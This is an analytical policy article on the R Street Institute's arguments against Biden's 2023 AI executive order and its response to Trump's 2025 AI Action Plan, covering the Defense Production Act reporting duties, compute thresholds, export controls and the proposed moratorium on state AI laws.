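# The R Street Institute on Biden's AI executive order and Trump's AI Action Plan

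## The R Street Institute and what Biden's 2023 order required

The R Street Institute is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. that says it works for free markets and "limited, effective government". It opposed Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on artificial intelligence, and largely welcomed the AI Action Plan that President Donald Trump's White House published in July 2025. Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street on 1 June 2012. According to its *About R Street* page, it has more than 70 staff and accepts no government funding. Some of its money comes from foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists a two-year grant of $1.25 million in March 2024, along with support for the institute's cybersecurity program.

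The writers who matter most to R Street's position on AI are Adam Thierer, Brandon Pugh and Haiman Wong, all profiled on its staff pages. Thierer covers technology policy and wrote the institute's main texts on Biden's order. He came to R Street in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and earlier jobs at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. Pugh, a lawyer and Army reservist, directed the cybersecurity and emerging threats team. He has since left, and the U.S. Army's *About the Office* page lists him as Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of the Army. Wong, a data scientist on the same team, joined in November 2023 and was still there in March 2026, according to the résumé that Wong (2026) gave to a House committee. She has since left.

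### Permissionless innovation and the internet model

Thierer had already written a book called *Permissionless Innovation* when he applied the phrase to algorithmic systems in March 2023, in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023). He argues that policymakers have to choose a default. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and release new technology without asking permission first, and the law deals with harms as they appear. Precautionary regulation restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough, which Thierer compares to treating inventions as "guilty until proven innocent". He grants that AI will need some safeguards, but he would supply them through voluntary standards, product recalls, consumer protection law and the courts.

 

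Under this approach, as Winter and Bullock describe it in *Radical Optionality*, government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning non-binding standards and guidance.

Supporters of the precautionary principle define it more mildly. Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University take it to mean considering possible future harms and acting before there is full certainty. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarizes their argument that some policymakers present any such caution as hostility to technology. A duty to report test results, for example, can be precautionary in Rosner and Bakir's sense without making anyone wait for permission.

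Thierer defends his default mostly with history. He writes that for much of the twentieth century, American regulators controlled telephones and broadcasting through licenses and price controls, which incumbents used to keep rivals out. His television example is DuMont, which tried to become a national network in the 1950s. Federal licensing policy favored local stations, DuMont failed, and viewers waited some thirty years for Fox to become the fourth network. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, by contrast, needed no license to sell a new machine or program, because the computer industry was "born free" of any regulator of its own. General consumer law and the common law still applied to it.

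In the R Street Institute's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, from June 2023, Thierer concludes from this history that lawmakers should regulate what AI systems do and leave alone the data, models and computing that go into them. He says rules on inputs rest on guesses about hypothetical harms, while rules on outcomes can wait for evidence. He adds that much of the necessary law already exists. The federal road safety agency used its ordinary recall power in February 2023 to make Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices that use machine learning, and employment discrimination law covers hiring software. Thierer wants Congress to look for gaps in existing law before it creates an AI agency.

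The precedent he cites most is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, released by President Bill Clinton on 1 July 1997. It sets out five principles: the private sector should lead; governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce; where government must act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment"; policy should respect the internet's decentralized character; and the same legal principles should hold across borders. Clinton's advisers still gave government a substantial role, including preventing fraud and protecting privacy and competition. They also doubted that the market and self-regulation would be enough for electronic payments in the long run.

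The framework was presidential policy, not a statute. In the *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, Clinton tells agency heads to follow the framework's principles, gives them thirteen assignments and asks for a progress report every six months. Congress acted separately. Thierer credited both Congress and Clinton when he testified to a House subcommittee in 2024. He wants to preserve Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

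### What an executive order can do without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Thierer told the subcommittee that such an order is "simply a statement of direction by a sitting president to his agencies". It must rest on the Constitution or an existing law, and a later president can revoke it. A president can use one to set priorities and deadlines or to tell agencies how to use powers they already hold, but not to appropriate money or give an agency authority that Congress has withheld.

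Biden wrote these limits into section 13 of his order (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies had to follow applicable law and stay within their appropriations, and the order gave private parties no right to sue under it. Biden therefore needed existing statutes to impose duties on companies, and he relied on two. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct and question industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

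Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), were outside the chain of command that the order used. Section 3, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), excludes them from its definition of "agency". This is why the order usually uses "shall" for cabinet secretaries and "is encouraged to" for independent regulators.

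Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the U.S. Code on Counsel Stack. Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

### Duties on companies

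Most of Executive Order 14110 concerns the government itself. Its direct demands on private companies are in section 4.2, where Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, are useful in many settings, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

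A company developing a model of this kind, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government on an ongoing basis about:

- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how the company secured them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

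The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, was to issue guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

Biden left the exact technical thresholds to Commerce but set interim ones. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim definition covered machines in a single data center, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running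 continuously at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

In Thierer's terms, the thresholds regulate inputs because they measure the computing that goes into a model, while the underlying definition is based on what the model can do. Section 4.2 requires companies to provide information, but it does not require them to get a license or other approval before training or releasing a model.

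The cloud computing provisions worked less directly, because Commerce had to write rules before any cloud company had a duty to report. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. Each report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that failed to pass on the same information, and a companion rule would require resellers to verify their customers' identities, including payment details and internet addresses. Biden based these provisions on the emergency powers statute and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

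### Instructions to agencies

Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST also had to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and handling AI risks published in January 2023. It had to produce guidelines for red-team testing and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities as well. These measures did not by themselves bind private developers.

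Biden's order went further for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the NIST framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators. White House officials then had to coordinate agencies in taking steps "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or other means. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) says that agencies would "consider" mandating the guidelines, which is weaker than the order's wording.

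The same summary errs in the other direction on the FTC. Dougall and Ostrowski write that the order instructs the commission to use its rulemaking authority, but Section 5.3 only encourages it "to consider, as it deems appropriate," whether to use its existing powers to keep AI markets fair and to protect consumers and workers. Section 8 similarly encourages all independent regulators to consider using their powers, and suggests that they clarify what they expect on transparency, including a regulated company's ability to explain how it uses AI models.

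The civil rights provisions mostly concern enforcing existing law. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate agencies' work against discrimination involving AI and to report within a year on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing and predictive policing. The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act and other statutes. The order also encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check lending models for bias, where possible.

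The order also used the government's influence as a large customer. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs agencies on spending and purchasing, had 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. The guidance was to set minimum practices that agencies must follow for systems affecting people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and a human remedy for adverse decisions. It would also recommend how to apply those practices to AI that agencies bought and how to test vendors' claims independently. OMB then had another 180 days to develop a way to make contracts consistent with the guidance. Vendors could expect to see these requirements in their contracts, but this part of the order placed no obligations on companies that sold nothing to the government. National security systems were exempt.

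In other instructions, Biden asked agencies to study or promote AI. Commerce had to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download, but the order did not restrict publishing those weights. The National Science Foundation had to launch a pilot program giving researchers access to computing and data. Biden also discouraged agencies from broadly banning their employees from using generative AI.

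### Visas and voluntary standards

On the day Biden signed the order, Thierer called its plans for skilled immigration "positive and much-needed" in R Street's first response, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. In February 2024, he advised a new House task force on AI to follow through on those plans.

The sentence he quoted in support, about expanding skilled immigrants' ability to "study, stay, and work" in the country, is not in section 5.1, which contains the visa measures and is worded more tentatively. Biden told the State and Homeland Security departments to take steps within 90 days to speed up visa processing and keep enough appointments available for AI specialists. He also ordered a program to seek out talent overseas and a public guide to the immigration system. But the Secretary of State only had to "consider" several larger changes, including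 letting foreign researchers and science students renew visas without leaving the United States and revising the list of skills that can require exchange visitors to go home for two years. Homeland Security was to continue its effort to modernize the H-1B visa for skilled workers. Nothing in the section raises the number of visas, which is a matter for Congress.

Thierer also saw "nothing wrong" with encouraging agencies to use NIST's risk framework, as long as it remained voluntary and flexible. The order left the framework voluntary for AI developers in general, but started a process that could make parts of it compulsory for owners of critical infrastructure.

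## The case against Biden's order, from its signing to its revocation

Thierer's first analysis appeared on the R Street Institute's website the day Biden signed the order. He objected more to what agencies might later build on the order than to its immediate requirements. Biden had left most of the details to the agencies, and Thierer did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. He feared "death by a thousand cuts", with many agencies each adding some oversight until developers needed layers of "bureaucratic permission slips" to launch a product.

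Thierer thought the order let agencies gradually turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and other loose guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". The order's plan for critical infrastructure gave him some grounds for this concern, but the plan did not cover AI developers in general.

Thierer worried more about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under its chair, Lina Khan, it had pursued large technology companies aggressively, and he thought it might become "America's de facto AI regulator". He read the order's encouragement of the FTC as approval to take on that role, though he also wrote that the agency already had AI systems "in its sights". The order gave Khan no new authority, though it could lend her political support.

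Thierer also warned that agencies could regulate AI indirectly through grants and contracts, by requiring companies that wanted federal money to develop their systems in a particular way. This objection had the firmest basis in the order, because OMB was to apply its minimum practices to contracts. Trump later used federal purchasing to shape AI models too, but for different ends.

Thierer's broadest worry was that Biden would follow Europe. He called the European Union an "innovation backwater" whose leading digital export was regulation. Five months later, he told Congress that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was hard to name any from Europe. The comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who testified on the same side, made a similar argument about the internet era but granted that there were "many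 other factors". Biden's order also differed from the law the EU was then preparing, which puts binding duties on private companies and requires some high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on the market.

Thierer saw some merit in the order beyond its immigration measures and voluntary use of NIST's framework. He accepted that it could "help promote positive AI outcomes along certain dimensions", and he later told Congress that some of its other provisions were "more reasonable".

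### Pugh and Chang's questions

Brandon Pugh and his colleague Amy Chang published a more measured assessment of the order for the R Street Institute on 31 October 2023. They looked mainly at cybersecurity and liked much of it. They called NIST "a proven leader" in voluntary standards and wrote that its red-team guidelines could help both government and industry. They also welcomed plans for the defense and homeland security departments to test AI tools that find weaknesses in government networks.

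Their doubts were mostly practical. They wanted the administration to clarify which developers had to report, what penalties they faced, whether the government could use the information against them, who would see it and how agencies would secure it. They pointed out that the federal government had suffered numerous security lapses. They asked for a definition of malicious use of cloud computing and questioned whether the reporting system would work at scale. They thought deadlines of 90 to 240 days encouraged hasty decisions, and they warned agencies not to treat the order as a "blank check".

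In a press comment reproduced in the R Street Institute's *AI Order Puts Agencies Front and Center in Building Safeguards*, Pugh called the White House's support "important" for pushing Congress to act and said he hoped it would keep up the pressure.

Some of their questions had partial answers. The interim computing thresholds indicated who had to report. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act provides criminal penalties for noncompliance. But nobody had explained how those penalties would apply inside a company. At the March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative William Timmons asked whether a chief executive or board members could go to jail. Neither Thierer nor Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, who defended the order, could tell him.

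Data security was harder to settle. The act limits when the government can publish information that a company has asked it to keep confidential, but that limit does not prevent theft. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, recalled that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. She also cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list" of American computing sites. Someone who favors strict AI regulation could raise this objection as easily as Thierer could, since it does not depend on permissionless innovation.

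### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

In October 2023, Thierer briefly said that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act. When he testified on 21 March 2024, he made this his main example of how the order exceeded statutory limits. He told the subcommittee that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a 1950s law meant to encourage production into a way to curtail innovation.

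Twenty state attorneys general had made the same point in a letter to the Commerce Department that February, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Thierer told the hearing that they also expected the process to entrench large incumbents. He makes the same charge against twentieth-century broadcasting rules.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the House Oversight Committee the fullest legal version of the argument. He said the act addresses threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defense and disaster recovery need. He saw no such threat, because the United States led the world in AI. Even if there were one, he said, the reporting duties in section 4.2 would only give the government sensitive information, not increase the supply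 of AI. He also objected on constitutional grounds that the act did not let a president "skip ahead" of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

The Biden administration answered that AI threatened national security seriously enough to justify using the act, according to a Politico report excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). At the hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly argued that Congress had left a vacuum, saying it had passed 31 laws that session and half of them named post offices. Turner Lee likewise said that Biden had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. These are reasons for wanting a president to do something about AI, but they do not establish that the act covered the reports.

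A better defense of the order starts with Biden's reliance on Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this use "far more modest" than compelling production under Title I, which lets the government force companies to accept contracts and allows it to allocate their goods. Thierer and Chilson measured the order against the act's production powers, but gathering information under Title VII does not have to involve production.

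The hearing record contains a related mistake. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies. Thierer replied, "Not that I am aware of", and Chilson said he knew of no case before the order. But the Commerce Department already had a regulation for collecting data from industry. In September 2024, it proposed permanent AI reporting rules as an amendment to that regulation, as the title page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) shows.

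A narrower question is whether Title VII covers safety test results and security plans. The order's stated purpose was to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense. On that view, a model that foreign spies can steal or that fails unpredictably is not a dependable supply. Chilson could reply that this reasoning would turn almost any safety rule into a supply measure, and he did complain that the order offered "no limiting principle". No court decided the matter before the revocation. The information-gathering power makes the order easier to defend than Thierer allowed, but his doubt about how far that power extends was reasonable.

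### How many companies the order bound

Thierer told the subcommittee that the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Huddleston went further and said developers of high-risk products had to "submit to government-run red teaming". The order required only reports from developers and imposed no such test.

The reporting requirement also applied to few companies. Chilson, a critic of the order, told the House Oversight Committee that the common understanding in October 2023 was that no existing model met the reporting threshold, although a company planning a larger one had to report as well. The threshold for computing clusters was also high, at 10^20 operations per second. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about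 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold.

Turner Lee stressed that the Defense Production Act applied only to certain parts of the order. Chilson fairly answered that the order contained 136 separate deliverables and was 88 times as long as the median executive order. Its definition of AI covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, which he thought could include the formulas in a complicated spreadsheet. The reporting duties used a much narrower definition, so an ordinary software company had nothing to report to Commerce, but agencies used the broad one when looking for places to act. Like Thierer, Chilson was concerned about the rules that might follow.

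### What had happened by January 2025

The reporting system developed slowly. Chilson had heard that Commerce sent requests to some companies in mid-December 2023. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration was preparing to use a Defense Production Act survey to make companies disclose large training runs and safety tests, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

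The proposed rule followed on 11 September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would report quarterly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on the largest computing clusters, with each report covering their plans for the next six months. This was less demanding than Mace had described in March, when she said firms would have to share their secrets "on a daily basis". Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, so the permanent reporting system never took effect.

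The back-door regime that Thierer predicted had not arrived either. NIST's framework was still voluntary. The FTC brought cases against AI companies, including five announced in September 2024, but it used its long-standing power over deceptive and unfair practices, which did not depend on Biden's order and remained after the revocation.

His warning about procurement came closest to being right. OMB issued a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI in March 2024 and another on buying AI later that year. Both were in force when Trump returned to office, and they mattered enough that he singled them out for revision. But like the order itself, they put no conditions on companies that didn't sell to the government.

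It is harder to tell whether the order slowed innovation. Chilson had predicted that some companies would keep their models below the threshold to avoid reporting. Thierer had pointed to an open model from the United Arab Emirates that was two and a half times the size of the largest American one, but that model came out in September 2023, before Biden signed the order. In July 2024, with the order in force, Meta released an open version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the Emirati model. Meta said training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. The order therefore did not stop American companies from building larger open models, though the release does not show what they would have built without it. In his article on the revocation, Thierer does not name any product that the order had delayed.

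The order was also in force for only fifteen months. Trump revoked it before anyone could see whether agencies would take several of the later steps that Thierer feared.

### The 10^26 threshold as a test of input rules

Thierer's principle that lawmakers should regulate what AI systems do, not their inputs, received some support in December 2026, almost two years after the revocation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many used "considerably less" than that, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the figures include the reinforcement learning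 that follows initial training. A commenter there pointed out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's very largest could have used more.

Biden's interim threshold would therefore have missed most of these models, despite their abilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits better algorithms for the efficiency and argues that computing power is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. Thierer makes a similar complaint, that rules on inputs rest on guesses.

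However, he expected input rules to burden developers for no good reason, whereas this one would have let highly capable models go unreported. Biden had also foreseen that the threshold might become outdated. Section 4.2(b) of his order required Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the department could have lowered the threshold or added other criteria without a new presidential order. Its only attempt, the rule it proposed in September 2024, kept the threshold at 10^26.

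Anthropic still supported using computing thresholds. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also wanted regulators to look at models' actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. He believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them.

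Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to test both what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, and to measure how much AI is contributing to the development of new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories. Such tests measure what a system can do, as Thierer recommends, but they take place before it has harmed anyone. He would presumably accept them if they were voluntary but object if a government required them. Kaplan's figures are good evidence against relying on computing power alone, but they do not settle whether governments should wait for harm before acting.

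### The revocation and Thierer's advice to Trump

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump did so on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, a list of "initial rescissions" of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 January, Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

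In the R Street Institute's response, Thierer said that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button". He called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said that Biden had encouraged agencies to think ambitiously about regulating AI, while Trump was trying to constrain them. This difference helps explain why Thierer, an opponent of policymaking by executive order, welcomed Trump's order, since a president needs less authority from Congress to restrain agencies than to impose duties on companies.

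He described the new order as starting a 180-day review, but the 180 days were the deadline for writing the AI Action Plan. Section 5, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, requires officials to review Biden-era actions "immediately".

Thierer's main advice was to return to the policy of Trump's first term. Trump had signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019 to launch an "American AI Initiative" and reduce barriers to using the technology. OMB then issued guidance on regulating AI, in which it told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard, to consider "forbearing from new regulations", and to prefer voluntary standards and pilot programs where these would work. OMB also raised the problem of burdensome and inconsistent state laws, which Thierer wanted Congress to preempt.

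He dated this memorandum to January 2020, when OMB released a draft for public comment. The final version is dated 17 November 2020, about two months before Trump, who had ordered it, left office, so agencies had little time to apply it under him. It also could not simply replace Biden's OMB memoranda, which Thierer said encouraged agencies to "micromanage AI developments", because it deals with how agencies regulate AI in the private sector. The government would still need some policy on how agencies use and buy AI themselves, which Biden's memoranda had covered.

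Thierer expected the AI Safety Institute to be harder to deal with. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST after Biden signed the order, to test advanced models and develop safety guidance. The order did not name the institute, and revoking the order did not close it. Thierer acknowledged that some people in Congress and industry wanted such a body to coordinate standards and represent the United States in talks with its foreign counterparts. He wanted the administration to insist that Congress authorize the institute and define its powers, if lawmakers thought it necessary, but he did not ask Trump to abolish it. He thought the new administration might end up keeping some of the other things Biden's order had left behind.

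## What R Street asked of the AI Action Plan and how it judged the result

On 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. OSTP received 10,068 eligible responses by the 15 March deadline, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page run by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The R Street Institute submitted two of them. Thierer wrote one on AI policy in general, and Pugh and Wong wrote the other on cybersecurity and privacy.

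### What the two filings asked for

In his filing for the R Street Institute, Thierer made his usual case for the internet policy of the 1990s. He added that R1, a powerful open-source model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, was a warning that the United States could lose its lead. He asked the administration to build on OMB's 2020 guidance by telling agencies to prefer evolving standards to rigid rules, regulate outcomes instead of inputs, and deal with AI sector by sector.

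His top priority was a national framework to displace the growing number of state AI laws. If Congress could not pass full preemption, he suggested a "learning period moratorium" that would limit new AI rules at every level of government for a set time.

Thierer also wanted regulators to leave room for open-source AI, because he thought heavy rules would hurt it more than closed models and that Chinese systems would fill the gap. He asked the administration to "carefully calibrate" its immigration policies so that the country kept its lead in AI talent, but he named no visa reform. He also wanted the administration to narrow a sweeping export-control rule that the Biden administration had issued in January. He accepted that some controls on hardware would remain, but argued that DeepSeek's progress showed how little they could do to hold China back.

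His energy proposals were more detailed. He thought data center developers should be able to choose their electricity supplier and build next to power plants. New plants typically waited five years for an agreement to connect to the grid, and he wanted regulators to finish reforming that process. He also wanted to free up every kind of energy, including renewables.

Thierer argued that training AI on copyrighted works should count as fair use, the exception that allows some uses without the owner's permission. He reasoned that a model learns ideas and does not reproduce particular expressions. He thought a licensing system would favor the large companies that could afford it. He also asked for a strong defense of free speech and, ideally, for Section 230's liability shield to cover new AI systems.

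In their filing for the R Street Institute, Pugh and Wong (2025) asked the government for more help. They wanted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write separate security frameworks for energy, finance, transportation and other sectors, as practical guidance rather than "compliance exercises". They also wanted CISA and NIST to define what security researchers may do when using AI to look for weaknesses.

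R Street asked the White House to support a federal privacy law that would replace a patchwork of about 20 state laws and set minimum requirements for data security. It also proposed tiered liability protection for open-source developers. Those who released low-risk tools, such as educational ones, would get broader protection if a third party misused their work.

Pugh and Wong also wrote that Biden's order had "imposed heavy-handed regulations on private-sector AI advancement", and misdated it to 2021. With that sentence they cited the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order*, a much milder 2023 assessment by Pugh and Chang. Pugh and Chang had written that the reporting duties were meant to harden AI developers against cyber risks, and said only that several aspects of the order made them "wary". The duties had not grown since then, because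 Commerce never finalized its reporting rule. Pugh and Wong may have used stronger language because they were writing to an administration that had just revoked the order.

### The plan and the verdicts

OSTP director Michael Kratsios, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. The White House published the 23-page document on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

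Thierer assessed the plan the same day in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. He wrote that it "aligns closely" with the priorities in both filings, and he linked its call for a "try-first" culture to permissionless innovation. His one stated objection was to "unnecessary regulatory elements", such as ensuring that language models are free of "top-down ideological bias". He also warned that Congress had to act because a future administration could easily undo the plan.

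Wong assessed the plan's security provisions on 24 July in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Wong praised the White House for treating cybersecurity as a condition of progress in AI, and singled out its support for open models, its plan for a center where critical infrastructure operators could share threat information, and its proposals on export controls. Wong wrote that the plan's success would depend on how agencies carried it out.

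The table compares the requests in the two filings with the text of the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter regulation by federal agencies | Granted | A review, led by OMB, to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI |
| Preemption or a moratorium | Partly granted | No call for a preemption law; agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
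| Support for open-source AI | Granted | Wider access to computing; help for small businesses adopting open models |
| Skilled immigration | Absent | Training for American workers only |
| Restraint on export controls | Mostly contrary | New controls on chipmaking components and tighter enforcement, but also a program to sell American AI to allies |
| Energy-market reform | Partly granted | Faster permits and grid connections; no right for data centers to choose a supplier |
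| Fair use for AI training | Absent | Nothing on copyright |
| Speech protections | Partly granted | A commitment to free speech, alongside an ideological test for government suppliers; nothing on Section 230 |
| Voluntary security guidance by sector | Partly granted | Homeland Security guidance on AI threats; standards for fields such as healthcare and energy |
| Federal privacy law | Absent | No proposal for one |
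| Tiered liability for open-source developers | Absent | No liability protection |

Thierer's phrase "aligns closely" fairly describes the plan's general approach to regulation, but it overstates how well the plan matched R Street's requests. He reminded readers that his filing had covered talent and copyright, but didn't mention that the White House had left both out.

The clearest gap in the plan is immigration, which it does not address. Around half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI startups, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. CSET notes that many respondents to OSTP, including Google, stressed immigration, and attributes the plan's silence to disagreement among Trump's supporters. Thierer objected to Biden's order, but it did more of what he wanted on immigration than the plan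 did.

The plan's silence on copyright weakened Thierer's position less, because he had argued that existing law was flexible enough and that courts should decide case by case, as they continued to do. Georgetown Law contrasts two rulings from 2025. In February, a judge found that Ross Intelligence, an AI legal search company, had not made fair use of copyrighted case summaries. In June, another judge found that Anthropic had made fair use of books it had bought. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggests that the plan may have left out copyright because of the limits of executive authority.

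Those limits do not explain why the plan omits support for a privacy law. Congress would have to pass the law, but Pugh and Wong had asked the White House only to "articulate support" for it, which required no legal power. Wong's July assessment does not mention that the request failed.

R Street's writers differed on export controls. The United States and its allies already restricted sales of major chipmaking machines to China, but not sales of many of the components inside them. The White House proposed to control those components too, and to press allies to match American restrictions, using tariffs if necessary. Wong welcomed the new controls as a way to close loopholes. Thierer had argued in March that the country should concentrate on outcompeting China, and he did not discuss export controls in his assessment of the plan.

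The two positions can be partly reconciled. Thierer's main target was Biden's January rule, which Commerce had said in May it would rescind, and he had left room for some hardware controls. Pugh and Wong had already asked in March for steps to keep critical AI components away from adversaries. But the two filings together did not make clear whether R Street wanted more or fewer controls on chipmaking.

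On energy, the White House adopted Thierer's aim of building faster but was less willing to rely on markets. It wanted to keep power plants from closing early, and CSET points out that it left wind and solar off its list of technologies to promote. *Trump's AI plan overlooks industry's looming power crisis* (Semafor, 2025) also faults the plan for adding little to what the administration had already said.

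### The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

Three weeks before the White House released the plan, the Senate rejected R Street's most ambitious idea, a "learning period" moratorium on certain AI regulations. Thierer first proposed it in May 2024, in R Street's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He wanted Congress to block new licensing schemes, any new general-purpose AI regulator and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt state rules that interfered with a national market. He would have left some traditional state responsibilities alone, including education, insurance and law enforcement.

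House Republicans put a version of Thierer's proposed AI moratorium in Trump's budget bill in May 2025. Thierer told a reporter that he had not written any of the language, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The House version restricted only state and local governments, whereas Thierer would have restrained federal regulators as well. It also stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed, while he had written mainly about new ones.

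Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the moratorium would bar states, for ten years, from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same way as other technology doing a comparable job. A general ban on deceptive business practices would therefore survive, but a rule requiring companies that use AI to assess its impact probably would not.

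R Street supported the moratorium for three reasons. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 21 May, Thierer said that American developers risked being caught between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. He argued that large companies could cope with dozens of different rules but that someone starting a company in a dorm room could not. He also repeated his argument that existing law covered most harms from AI.

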